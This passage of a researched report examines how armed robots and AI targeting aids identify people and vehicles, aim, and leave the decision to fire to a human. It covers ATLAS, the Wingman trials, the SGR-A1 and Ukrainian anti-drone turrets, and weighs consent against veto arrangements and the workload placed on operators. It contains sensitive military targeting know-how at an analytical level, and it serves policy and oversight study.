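| Person hors de combat | No, unless the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape | Capture, an expressed wish to surrender, or incapacity | Raised hands, but not always incapacity |

Appearance is most useful for recognising regular soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its guidance on direct participation in hostilities that uniforms, insignia and equipment normally show who belongs to a state's regular forces. Members are not civilians, whatever their job or conduct, so an army driver is a combatant even when not fighting. Irregular forces may have no uniform, and membership then depends on what a person does for the group. In a civil war, the ICRC counts people as members of an armed group only if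 their continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities.

For civilians, conduct matters more than appearance. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions together:

- It is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or things.
- There is a direct causal link between the act, or a military operation of which it is an integral part, and the harm.
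- It is specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

Many commentators dispute parts of this guidance. *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) compares it with the U.S. Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, which calls for weighing the circumstances as a whole instead of applying a fixed three-part test.

Software that labels someone "person with rifle" leaves most of the legal question open. The person could be an enemy soldier, a friendly soldier, a police officer, a medic armed for self-defence, a farmer guarding animals, or a soldier about to surrender. A more accurate classifier would not distinguish between them, because the label is correct for all of them.

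### Combat identification and positive identification

Combat identification means sorting the people and vehicles in an area into friendly, enemy and neutral. A gun crew's most urgent task is usually to check whether a person or vehicle is friendly, because a mistake can lead to fratricide. Positive identification is the reasonable certainty that a target is lawful under the orders in force, which the crew needs to decide whether they may shoot.

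A gunner who recognizes a surrendering soldier as an enemy has made a correct combat identification, but the soldier is not a lawful target. A man in civilian clothes who is firing at the crew may be a lawful target even if nobody knows which group he belongs to.

The law applies whatever orders are in force. "Weapons free" permits a crew to fire at targets that it has not identified as friendly, but the customary rules still require each side to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. That doubt remains if a crew has established only that the person is not one of its own.

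Bryant describes identification as a gradual build-up of evidence. For example, a soldier in Afghanistan sees a person, a military uniform and an AK-47, and each sight strengthens the impression of an enemy. The impression weakens when the soldier recognises an Afghan police officer. In a simulation based on this idea, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a village and decided whom to engage. When the briefing mentioned a general threat, they reported more hostile people but were not significantly better at spotting the real ones. They also wrongly identified slightly more friendly or neutral people as hostile, although the evidence for that increase was marginal.

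### What a transponder's "no reply" means

Some armies have developed devices to identify their own forces directly. Bryant describes a version for foot soldiers in which a unit on the rifle sends a coded laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet decodes it and replies. A reply is good evidence that the person is friendly. If there is no reply, the person may be hostile, neutral or friendly, because civilians carry no transponder and a friendly soldier's may be missing or broken.

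Suppose a gunner can see 100 people, of whom 10 are friendly soldiers, 5 are enemies and 85 are civilians. The gunner queries everyone, and 9 of the 10 friendly soldiers' transponders reply. The 91 people who gave no reply are 85 civilians, 5 enemies and 1 friendly soldier, so the chance that any one of them is an enemy is about 5.5 per cent, up from 5 per cent before the query. The device has greatly reduced the risk of shooting a friendly soldier but has hardly helped the gunner tell enemies from civilians.

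"No reply" therefore means "unknown", and the device gives no basis for a display to mark such people as enemies. Even when the display marks them as unknown, soldiers have trouble relying on these devices to the right degree.

### What the robot's camera removes and adds

A person standing beside the robot could look around freely, but its operator sees only what the camera is pointing at, and zooming in narrows that view. At 500 metres, with a 50-degree field of view, the camera's 640-pixel-wide image covers a strip about 470 metres across, but a man is less than one pixel wide. With a 5-degree view, he is about seven pixels wide, but the strip is only 44 metres across. The operator can examine him more closely but can no longer see any children standing 50 metres to his left.

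An ordinary single camera also lacks the depth perception of two eyes, which can make an object's size and shape harder to judge. *Handheld threat object identification performance of 2D visible imagery* (Krapels, Driggers and colleagues, 2005) compared flat and stereo pictures of 12 objects, including ones people might confuse, such as a mobile phone and a hand grenade. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to one point, not the shape of the whole scene. Unless the robot has microphones, the operator also misses shouts, the language people are speaking and the direction of gunfire.

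Local knowledge is harder to replace. Bryant's team found that learning about the enemy, the terrain and the local culture before a mission contributed greatly to identifying people correctly. Transponders and tracking displays did not provide this knowledge. A soldier who has patrolled a village for a month may know the old man who carries a shotgun to his orchard each morning. A remote operator could know this only if someone passed it on.

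A robot may carry sensors that work better than a soldier's eyes. A thermal camera can pick out people in the dark and usually sees through fog better than an ordinary camera. Zooming in can show that what looked like a weapon is a tool. But a thermal image can hide a medical emblem, just as it hides the painted markings of friendly troops.

A drone overhead can show what is behind a wall, where a person came from and who else is there. This helps the operator judge conduct, since a single frame is often not enough. But the view from above can make objects harder to recognise. Sjaardema and colleagues cite research in which the share of aircraft that people identified correctly varied by as much as 60 per cent with the viewing angle.

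### Why classifiers fail on unfamiliar scenes

A classifier is software that labels what it finds in a picture. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes military systems that recognise soldiers, weapons and vehicles in live video using deep learning, which trains software on many examples. Such software learns which visual patterns went with each label in its training pictures, and it has no separate information about what makes someone a soldier.

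A simple classifier might have only two labels, "soldier" and "civilian". It gives each label a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual conversion depends only on the gap between the scores. Scores of 6 for soldier and 4 for civilian become 88 and 12 per cent. Scores of 1 and −1 give the same percentages, although the lower scores may mean that the picture resembles neither label closely. The classifier can therefore label a man "soldier, 88 per cent" when his clothing is unlike anything in the training pictures. Designers can add an "unknown" label, but they then have to decide how poor a match must be to receive it.

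People have similar trouble when the usual signs become unreliable. In an experiment by Bryant and a colleague, participants shot more friendly figures when a friend might show a prominent feature normally associated with enemies. When the enemies' features were uncertain instead, participants missed more enemies but did not shoot more friends.

Decoys cause a different failure. A good dummy tank has the shape of a tank and perhaps its heat, so the software may correctly recognise the pattern and still mislead the operator about what is there. In bad weather the picture loses detail. In a simplified calculation that Sjaardema and colleagues reproduce, the chance of detecting a target at the longest distance considered falls from about 85 per cent in perfectly clear air to 32 per cent when the air lets through only a tenth of the signal. The calculation is for human viewers, but a classifier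 would have to work from the same poor picture.

Few public test results exist for classifying people in combat, so it is hard to say how often any of these failures occurs in the field. Wood and colleagues argue that each type of military system has its own limits and needs its own assessment, so results do not easily carry over from one type to another.

A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to an attack, while one by a decision aid does harm only if a person acts on it (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*). In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) warn against relying too much on that difference, arguing that aids that identify and nominate targets can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in the decision.

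### An armed farmer

A man walking along the edge of a field with a rifle could look the same, down to his walk and clothes, whether he is a civilian protecting his animals from thieves or is on his way to an ambush. If he is protecting his animals, he is not taking a direct part in hostilities, because he is not acting in support of either side. If he is going to an ambush, he may already have lost his protection, since the ICRC's guidance treats travelling to and from a hostile act as part of it.

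He might instead belong to an armed group and have a continuous combat role in it. In the ICRC's view, the other side could then attack him even while he was ploughing unarmed. Residents of unoccupied territory who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader, carry them openly and respect the laws of war are not civilians either.

The operator therefore needs to know where the man is going, what he has been doing and whether he belongs to a group. Longer observation, reports from other units and local knowledge could help. If doubt remains after feasible checks, the operator must presume that the man is protected.

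### A wounded soldier crawling away

The software may be right that a wounded person is an enemy soldier, because being wounded does not remove him from the armed forces. Not every wound puts him out of the fight, either. The legal definition of "hors de combat", as the ICRC gives it, covers someone whom wounds have incapacitated and who is "therefore incapable of defending himself", provided he abstains from hostile acts and does not attempt to escape.

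A wounded soldier who is crawling may be looking for help, making for cover from which to shoot, or trying to rejoin his unit. The condition about escape is easiest to apply to a prisoner and harder to apply to a man dragging himself out of the open, who may be too badly hurt to defend himself or get away. The operator has to consider whether the man still has a weapon within reach, whether he can use it, and what he does next. On a thermal screen, he may look much like an uninjured soldier crawling into a firing position.

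The label may also be out of date. If the software marked him as an enemy while he was running and shooting, it may keep that label after he falls. The label would still be correct about his side, but he may no longer be a lawful target. The customary rules require an attacker to do everything feasible to stop an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

### A soldier in the enemy's captured uniform

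A classifier that relies on clothing will mislabel an enemy soldier as friendly if he wears a uniform captured from the gunner's own side. International law prohibits the improper use of an enemy's uniform, but wearing one does not change the soldier's status as an enemy combatant. The gunner may still attack him unless he is hors de combat.

A friendly soldier may also look like an enemy to both the software and the operator, for example if he has put on a captured jacket because his own is soaked. If his transponder works, a query can prevent the mistake. But a query cannot expose an enemy in a friendly uniform, because a friendly soldier with a dead battery would not reply either. To tell those two apart, the operator needs information from outside the image, such as a radio check with nearby units or a reliable account of where they are.

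## Aiming: automatic tracking and the computed shot

Even a gunner who has correctly identified an enemy soldier can easily miss him. Suppose a bullet takes one second to reach a man 700 metres away. In that second it falls nearly five metres, ignoring air resistance, and a jogging man moves about three. If the gun points a tenth of a degree too far to one side, the bullet passes more than a metre from where the gunner wanted it. Four functions take over most of this problem:

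- Stabilisation holds the gun and its camera steady while the vehicle pitches and rolls.
- Range finding measures the distance to the target, usually with a laser.
- Ballistic calculation works out how far above and ahead of the target the gun must point, given the distance, the ammunition and the target's movement.
- Automatic tracking follows a target that the gunner has selected on the screen and keeps the gun on it.

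Tracking is especially useful on a robot because the gunner's picture arrives late. With a delay of a quarter of a second, a man running at four metres a second is a metre from where the screen shows him. Software on the robot can correct the aim without waiting for the gunner's next command. According to DVIDS, this is one purpose of the Autonomous Remote Engagement System (ARES), an aid for remotely operated guns. Barth (2026) reports that in April 2026 the U.S. Army tested newer software that lets a CROWS mount hit drones while its vehicle is moving.

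People dispute automatic tracking and computed aiming less than any other part of automation because a person has already chosen the target, engineers can test accuracy on a range, and both the crew and people nearby are better off with fewer stray shots. Tanks have had laser rangefinders and ballistic computers for decades. The gunner still has to watch the tracking, since the software follows a patch of the image and may stay with the wrong person when two people cross.

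### ATLAS and the request for engagements three times faster

Automatic aiming becomes more contentious when engineers connect it to software that finds targets. In February 2019 the Army asked companies and universities for ideas for such a system, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS). The Army wanted ground vehicles to "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster than the current manual process". Quartz reported the request under a headline about turning tanks into "AI-Powered Killing Machines".

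Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, told Quartz that he expected the United States to drop its limits on full autonomy as soon as it was politically convenient. He later said that the United Nations essentially defined lethal autonomy as acquiring, identifying and engaging targets.

Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) attributes much of the alarm to military vocabulary. Soldiers use "lethality" for anything that makes a weapon more effective, including a new infrared sensor, and "engagement" can mean a conversation over tea with a tribal elder. This only partly excuses the wording, because in the Army's gunnery steps, engaging a target means aiming and firing at it, which is how the public understood the request.

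Within hours of the notice appearing, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, contacted the Army to head off a "firestorm" of bad publicity. According to Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019), the defence secretary's office suggested changes to the text. The Army left the programme unchanged but added a paragraph to the notice. Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* reproduces the paragraph, in which the Army placed the programme under Directive 3000.09, denied any change in policy, and promised to check all uses of machine learning against the department's legal and ethical standards.

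The new paragraph guaranteed less than some reports suggested. The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", although BBC's *US seeks to allay fears over killer robots* describes it as requiring a human finger on every trigger. The engineers quoted in Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* gave firmer assurances. Bob Stephan, the project officer, said the gun could not fire unless a soldier pressed a palm switch. Don Reago, who directed the Army's night-vision laboratory, said the software might point out a person who appeared to be carrying a weapon, but the soldier would judge whether that person was hostile. The crew could add objects to the software's list, delete them or turn the system off. Before firing, the gunner was supposed to examine the chosen object through the gunsight, which gave the most detailed view. Russell replied that the Army could easily remove the approval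 step later.

Remarks by the Army's acquisition chief, Bruce Jette, strengthened that worry. In May 2019 he described a turret that, once he had switched it on, "hunts for targets and then goes and kills them". He argued that it was easier to build the whole sequence first and add break points for people afterwards. In *Top US Army official*, Field (2019) thinks Jette was probably talking about ATLAS. Jette planned to add a human interface, so his remarks do not show that the Army intended to let the gun fire by itself. But they suggest that the human decision was an addition to a machine that could work without it.

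### The 2020 prototype

The Army had changed "Automated" in the system's name to "Aided" by October 2020, when it showed reporters a prototype at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. An infrared sensor on top of an experimental vehicle rotated continuously to scan the range. Software picked out possible targets and showed a picture of each on the left side of a touchscreen. When a reporter from Breaking Defense tapped a picture, a 50 mm cannon about 20 yards away turned to aim at that target. The system also proposed which ammunition to use. The operator could then approve the settings and fire, adjust them, or disengage, according to C4ISRNET. The Army had disabled the firing button for the reporters.

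The best-known claim about ATLAS is that it lets a crew engage three targets in the time it normally takes to engage one. *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, an Army video (Thompson, 2020), gives this figure, but officials at the demonstration declined to tell C4ISRNET how much faster the system was than a traditional crew. The figure matches the speed-up the Army had asked for in 2019, so it may be a restatement of the goal rather than a measurement. About 40 soldiers had tried the system by then, mostly in virtual reality, and none had fired live ammunition with it.

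The Army planned a live-fire demonstration for the following weeks. In November 2022 it tested ATLAS on an M1 tank during a five-week exercise in California, according to The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System*. The tank carried laser equipment for scoring hits in mock battles. Aided target recognition had still not reached the field in 2025.

### Armed robots on the gunnery range

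The Army has published live-fire scores for experimental armed robots, although their crews made little use of aiming aids. In October 2018, as part of a programme called Wingman, a crew of soldiers and a crew of Marines at Fort Benning in Georgia took turns riding in one Humvee and operating another, which was uncrewed and armed with a machine gun. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019) describe the division of work in *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*. One person drove the robot, one searched with a long-range sensor, one aimed and fired the gun, and the commander authorised each engagement. An engineer drove the crewed vehicle.

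Each run had seven engagements worth up to 100 points each, and evaluators exposed the targets for 50 seconds. Speed and crew communication counted toward the score. In runs with blanks or no ammunition, the commander judged when the crew had dealt with a target, so those runs tested procedure more than aim. In live-fire runs, the robot had to stand still with its wheels blocked.

| Run | Soldiers' score (of 700) | Marines' score (of 700) |
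|---|---|---|
| No ammunition, 22 October | 519 | 477 |
| Live, 23 October | 306 | 178 |
| Blanks, 24 October | 655 | 543 |
| No ammunition, 24 October (two runs) | 672 and 683 | 516 and 601 |
| No ammunition, 25 October | 677 | 579 |
| Live, 25 October | 563 | 327 |

In the first live run, each crew failed to fire in three of the seven engagements. The gun also misfired, jumped upwards on the gunner's screen in the middle of a trigger pull, and once fired at such a high angle that the crew had to cease fire. Another time, it kept firing after the gunner had released the safety switch. Crew members reported feeling unsafe with it.

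Some of the jumping occurred because the mount was designed to raise the gun when a gunner moved it while disarmed. The developers had not expected crews to disarm the gun after every target, as their training required.

The crews had no aiming aid in the live runs, so the live scores do not show whether one helps. ARES worked in the simulator, where both crews found it very helpful, but it was off on the real robot, where an elevation fault made it point inaccurately. The crews asked to have it. They also wanted a quicker way to mark a target as friendly or hostile, because the commander had to go through several menus to do it, and faster aiming would not have shortened that long delay.

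Scores were higher in 2020 at Fort Carson in Colorado, where soldiers in two modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled four robots with machine guns. Lacdan (2020), in *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*, gives the maximum control distance as 2,000 metres, and less in dense forest. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, list the four crews' totals as 299, 600, 684 and 685 out of 700. The 684 is probably a misprint, because that crew's seven scores add up to 689. A crew needs 70 points to qualify in an engagement. Two crews qualified in all seven engagements, one in six and the weakest in three. The weakest crew was also the least experienced, and was slow to identify targets and to fire.

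Automation probably does not explain the good scores. Brewer and colleagues found that the soldiers did many tasks by hand, even after substantial training on the new systems. On a scale from 1 to 7, the robots' drivers rated them 1.57 for trustworthiness and the gunners 3.50. The soldiers had some reason for caution. Brigadier General Richard Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, said that target recognition worked when the vehicle was stationary but was still a challenge on the move, according to Janes. The weapon's stabilisation also needed work.

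*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports similar trouble in a more recent Army test. An armed four-legged robot malfunctioned during a live-fire event, and only four of the six soldiers aligned its sights and completed a practice round.

### Does better aim spare bystanders?

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told Quartz that ATLAS could reduce civilian casualties and fratricide. He said it would ideally give the operator as much time as possible to decide and then fire accurately.

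Accurate fire protects people near a correctly chosen target. If each round has a probability h of hitting and a crew fires single rounds until one hits, an average of (1 − h)/h rounds will go astray. Raising h from 50 to 90 per cent cuts that average from one stray round per target to one for every nine targets.

But if the gunner has mistaken a bystander for an enemy, better aim makes the bystander more likely to die. A first miss might have given the bystander time to take cover or call out, or given the crew time to notice the mistake.

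A simple model shows when better aim reduces the number of bystanders hit. Suppose a crew fires one round at each target. Let h be the chance that a round hits its target, w the share of targets who are really bystanders, and s the chance that a round that misses its target hits a bystander instead. The average number of bystanders hit per round is then wh + s(1 − h). Raising h reduces this number only if s is greater than w. The figures in the table are invented.

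| Situation | Bystanders hit per 100 rounds when 50% of rounds hit | When 90% hit |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded street, careful identification (w = 2%, s = 10%) | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Open country, poor identification (w = 10%, s = 1%) | 5.5 | 9.1 |

Better aim more than halves the harm in the crowded street but increases it by about two-thirds in open country. This is because nearly all the harm in open country comes from choosing the wrong person. A "bystander" here could also be a friendly soldier.

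The model assumes that a round that hits its target harms nobody else, which is not true of explosive shells. When the Breaking Defense reporter tapped a group of infantry dummies, the ATLAS prototype selected a burst of shells that would explode among them. Army scientists have calculated that two well-placed shells of this kind can kill as many infantry as 96 non-explosive rounds. Firing far fewer rounds means fewer can go astray, but even a perfectly aimed shell may wound a civilian beside the target. An operator who accepts the recommended ammunition therefore also accepts a judgement about who else might be hurt.

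Better aim may also encourage crews to shoot from farther away. The prototype's 50 mm rounds fly twice as far as the 25 mm rounds fired by the Army's Bradley. With the hypothetical camera described earlier, a viewer could tell a weapon from civilian equipment only within about 250 metres. If the gun can hit a man at 1,500 metres, the crew can shoot him without coming close enough to see what he is carrying.

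### Where the saved seconds go

Scharre's argument also depends on crews using the saved time to examine the target. Suppose an unaided crew takes four seconds to find a target, three to examine it, and five to aim and fire, for a total of 12. If an aid cuts the first and last steps to one second each, the crew can examine the target for the same three seconds and fire after five, or examine it for ten and still fire after 12.

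Neither option would meet the Army's original goal of making engagements three times faster. Meeting it would require four-second engagements, with only two seconds to examine the target. If examination takes more than a third of an unaided engagement, no aid can make the whole engagement three times faster without shortening the examination. This limit applies even if software finds the next target in the background, because one person still has to examine each target in turn.

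The engineers' public statements mostly favour shooting sooner. The ATLAS project's slogan was "time is a weapon", and Ben Goldman, who led the Navy's work on ARES, told NAVSEA that its goals included faster engagements. This makes military sense because the side that sees the other and fires first usually survives a tank battle. Scharre himself told Quartz that saving even fractions of a second was valuable. A crew that expects an enemy tank to fire at any moment is unlikely to use the time saved to look at the target for longer.

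The Army might also use the time to reduce the crew. In 2020 it hoped software would let one person do the work of both commander and gunner. Both now normally look at a target before the gun fires, so combining their jobs would remove a check on identification. The Breaking Defense reporter doubted the idea because a crew might need someone free to interpret the information arriving from drones, robots and satellites.

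None of the trials at Fort Benning, Fort Carson or Aberdeen compared how often aided and unaided crews chose the wrong target. Laboratory experiments come somewhat closer. In *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues, 2024), soldiers searched simulated thermal scenes for the one person holding a rifle. Precise cues helped them substantially, but cues that pointed slightly to one side did harm. An error of one degree amounts to nearly nine metres at 500 metres. In the densest scenes, where people stood half a metre apart, a cue with that error would point about 17 people away from the gunman. The experiment mainly measured search time, so it doesn't show how a crew would use the seconds that a good cue saves.

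The 40 soldiers in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* also had to decide whether to shoot. Highlighting the approaching soldier neither made them look at him sooner nor reduced their errors in telling friend from enemy. According to the study, an aid could improve such decisions by showing which side the person is on, or by finding him sooner so that there is more time to judge. This aid did neither, but the experiment was a weak test of the benefit of extra time, because the approaching soldier could appear in only four places and was easy to find without help.

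The same experiment suggests a limit to how much extra time can help. When the camouflage was clear, participants decided at an average distance of 33 metres and were wrong 7 per cent of the time. When it was an almost even mixture of the friendly and enemy patterns, they waited until the soldier was 22 metres away and were still wrong half the time.

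## The decision to fire, to keep firing and to stop

Once software has found a target and aimed the gun, the gun can either wait for the operator's consent or fire unless the operator vetoes the shot. Both arrangements can use the same camera, software and gun, and they give the same results as long as the operator examines every target in time. If the operator is late, distracted or cut off, the gun fires only under the veto arrangement.

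### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a Sheffield roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, divides human control into five levels in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He adapted them from research on how people supervise machinery.

| Level | Who does what | Arrangement | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Consent | Ideal |
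| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Consent | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Consent | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | Veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without anyone's involvement | Neither | Unacceptable |

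Sharkey therefore rejects both veto and one form of consent. At level 3, he argues, automation bias leads operators to stop looking for evidence against the machine's choice. Operators who think quickly and automatically also overlook what the picture leaves out. They may see a man firing a rifle, for example, and not consider that he could be shooting at a wolf. At level 4 the operator has even less time to doubt, and the attack goes ahead unless somebody finds a reason to stop it, which reverses the legal presumption that protects civilians. Sharkey told Army Technology that a person who can only veto the machine's choice does not have meaningful control. Most participants in the international debate agree that control must be more than a chance to abort at the last moment, according to Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force*.

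Levels 2 and 3 differ less than Sharkey's verdicts suggest. The ATLAS prototype was at level 2 when it offered the gunner several pictures to choose from, but with only one picture on the screen, the gunner's task would have been the same as at level 3. Sharkey's level 1 requires full awareness of the target area and enough time to deliberate, and an unaided tank crew that fires within seconds has neither. How much time and information the operator has probably matters more than whether a person or a machine noticed the target first.

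Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use almost the same five levels, but propose rules under which the required level depends on the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task, rather than a single level for all weapons. They also describe level 4 more favourably, as supervision by a person who can override the machine's choices and abort the attack, without mentioning a short deadline.

### Three ways to divide the work

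In the simplest design, the operator picks the target and the machine aims. The software does not identify targets, so the operator has no suggestion to defer to. The operator can still choose the wrong target, and can engage only as many targets as one person can find.

A machine that proposes targets for approval can find more of them, but its operator starts with a candidate the machine has already picked and has to look for reasons to reject it. If the machine fires unless stopped, the operator has to find those reasons before a deadline that the machine sets.

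In an invented example, software selects 100 targets in a busy hour, and 10 of them are wrong. The operator has time to study only 50 of the targets, chosen at random. The operator recognises 80 per cent of the wrong targets they study and never rejects a right one.

| Arrangement | Enemies fired at | Wrong targets fired at |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, and the operator leaves unstudied targets alone | 45 | 1 |
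| Consent, and the operator approves unstudied targets anyway | 90 | 6 |
| Veto | 90 | 6 |

Giving the operator a veto doubles the number of enemies engaged and produces six times as many wrongful shootings. Requiring the operator's consent avoids this only if the operator is willing to let targets go when there is no time to examine them. An operator who approves those targets anyway gets the same results as one with a veto.

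### South Korea's SGR-A1

The SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin completed in 2006 for the border with North Korea, is often used as an example of both consent and veto because people dispute which it used. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes it as a consent system. The gun alerted an operator when it detected a person, and the operator then took control, gave a warning through the gun's audio equipment and decided whether to fire. Each gun reportedly needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. Human Rights Watch (2012) also wrote that the gun could fire if a human gave the command.

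Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, collected the evidence that Samsung's sentry gun had an automatic mode. A California Polytechnic State University report for the U.S. Navy's research office and several news outlets described such a mode. In 2007 the leader of Samsung's development team said that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could make that decision. The wording is weak evidence, since an engineer might say the same of a gun that cannot fire by itself. Samsung denied that such a mode existed. It said in 2007 that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 that the gun could not fire automatically.

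Sources disagree about where the SGR-A1 was deployed. AFP's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) relayed a report that the army had installed one at a guard post inside the Demilitarised Zone. SIPRI maintains that no such gun ever served there because the 1953 armistice bans weapons in the zone, and adds that the army tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq and has since retired it. The public evidence supports the view that soldiers operated the gun in a mode that required their consent to fire, but does not settle whether it also had an automatic mode.

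The history of another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, is clearer. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to carry out every step by itself. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM provided three modes: one that requires a password and a manual command to fire, one that a person supervises and can override, and one without supervision. DODAAM told reporters that every customer had chosen the first. An owner could presumably switch modes without modifying the gun. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes ten newer weapons that all have a human approval step, which it would be technically possible to remove.

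Velez-Green argues that, at this border, letting operators veto shots would be better than requiring them to approve each one. Several groups of attackers crossing at once could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot, and a sniper could escape before they did so. He considers the risk to civilians small because, he says, there are none in the zone, and he reports that Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat any human there as an enemy. But he says only that most North Korean refugees take other routes, so some may cross the zone. The gun could also reportedly recognise raised arms, a feature that would be pointless if everyone in front of it were a lawful target.

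### One press against a drone

In May 2026 Ukraine announced a small turret for shooting down drones, including those that trail a fibre-optic cable, which makes them immune to jamming. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret* says that the turret detects and tracks a drone and calculates its path by itself, and that the operator confirms the engagement with one button press. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* (2026) dates the published footage to 9 May and says that the K-2 brigade was the first to use the turret. This is level 3, which Sharkey rejects, but there are good reasons to judge it less harshly when the target is a drone.

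A drone cannot surrender, lie wounded or turn out to be a civilian, but the operator still has to consider whether it is friendly, or even a drone at all. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* describes telling a bird from a Shahed attack drone as the first task of Sky Sentinel, another Ukrainian turret. Software can help by measuring speed and flight path. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on facts such as membership of a force, conduct and intention, which software cannot measure. Firing by mistake at an apparent drone also usually does less harm than firing by mistake at a person, since it destroys a bird or a friendly drone.

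The operator also has very little time to study a target. The jet-powered Geran-5, one of the drones that Sky Sentinel has to stop, covers a kilometre in about six seconds at top speed, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja ma drony odrzutowe, a Ukraina karabin z „komputerowym okiem”*. The company that runs the turrets around Kyiv gives their effective range as two kilometres, which the drone would cross in about 12 seconds at that speed.

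Firing can still endanger people, because bullets that miss fall to the ground. Інше ТВ's *Як бойові лазери і приватні ППО закривають небо України від ворога* (2026), which carries a BBC News Ukraine report, describes journalists running for cover when a Sky Sentinel began to turn during an air-raid alert. The gun fires 750 to 850 rounds a minute, and its operator sits tens of kilometres away. Nobody can check the surroundings in the last few seconds, so the people who choose the site and keep others away from it must judge beforehand whether it is safe to fire there. An operator about to shoot at a person cannot rely on an earlier judgement, because that person's status may change at any moment.

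Accounts differ on whether an operator must press a button even once for Sky Sentinel to fire. The BBC journalists reported that the operator confirms each engagement, and ITC.ua's *Hunter of «Shahed»* also mentions human authorisation. But according to Babel's *Ukrainian military shoots down Russian jet UAVs from robotic turrets*, the air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said the turrets can open fire without direct intervention by an operator. *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (Ayobami, 2026) reports that he told AFP they "eliminate the human factor". He may have meant human error in aiming, which is how the Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* quotes him. The defence ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception,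 according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. If Ukraine follows those rules, the turrets fire only with a person's consent.

### Seventy-two seconds in every minute

An operator's consent protects people only if the operator has time to study each cue. Suppose an aid gives six cues a minute and the operator needs 12 seconds for each one. The operator can study only five a minute, so after ten minutes ten cues are waiting and the newest will wait about two minutes.

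Slightly fewer cues would not solve the problem, because cues do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and the operator takes them in order, the average wait according to queueing theory is rs/(2(1 − r)) seconds, where s is the study time in seconds and r is the share of the operator's time spent on cues. At four cues a minute, r is 0.8 and the average wait is 24 seconds, long enough for a walking man to cover more than 30 metres. At three cues a minute, the average wait is nine seconds.

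Three cues a minute may be the practical limit, because the operator also has to search for people the aid has missed and watch what happens after each shot. If those tasks take a third of the time, 40 seconds of each minute remain, enough for three cues. Velez-Green imagines operators at a distant base each watching several sentry guns. Three guns that each gave two cues a minute would create 72 seconds of work every minute, which is impossible for one operator.

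An overloaded operator can study each cue for less time, ignore some cues or approve some without studying them. An army can reduce each operator's load by adding operators, raising the targeting aid's threshold so that it gives fewer cues, or using software to select the cues that most need human review.

### Sending the hard cases to a person

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, tested software that divides cases between itself and a person according to workload. Participants watched a simulated radar screen and labelled moving objects as hostile or not. They clicked on an object to see its speed, altitude, origin and other details, then followed a decision tree. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would label 87 per cent of hostile objects and 4.6 per cent of harmless ones as hostile.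 The software used a cruder tree, with rates of 81 and 18 per cent.

The first experiment measured how people performed under different loads. Each of the 28 participants did 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, and the computer randomly labelled any objects the participant had not labelled in time. The results were close to a simple model in which a person takes 12 seconds per object, and so labels up to ten per round, while each remaining object has an even chance of being labelled correctly. The table shows the rates this model implies.

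| Objects in two minutes | Hostile objects labelled correctly | Harmless objects labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or 9 | 87% | 5% |
| 12 | 81% | 12% |
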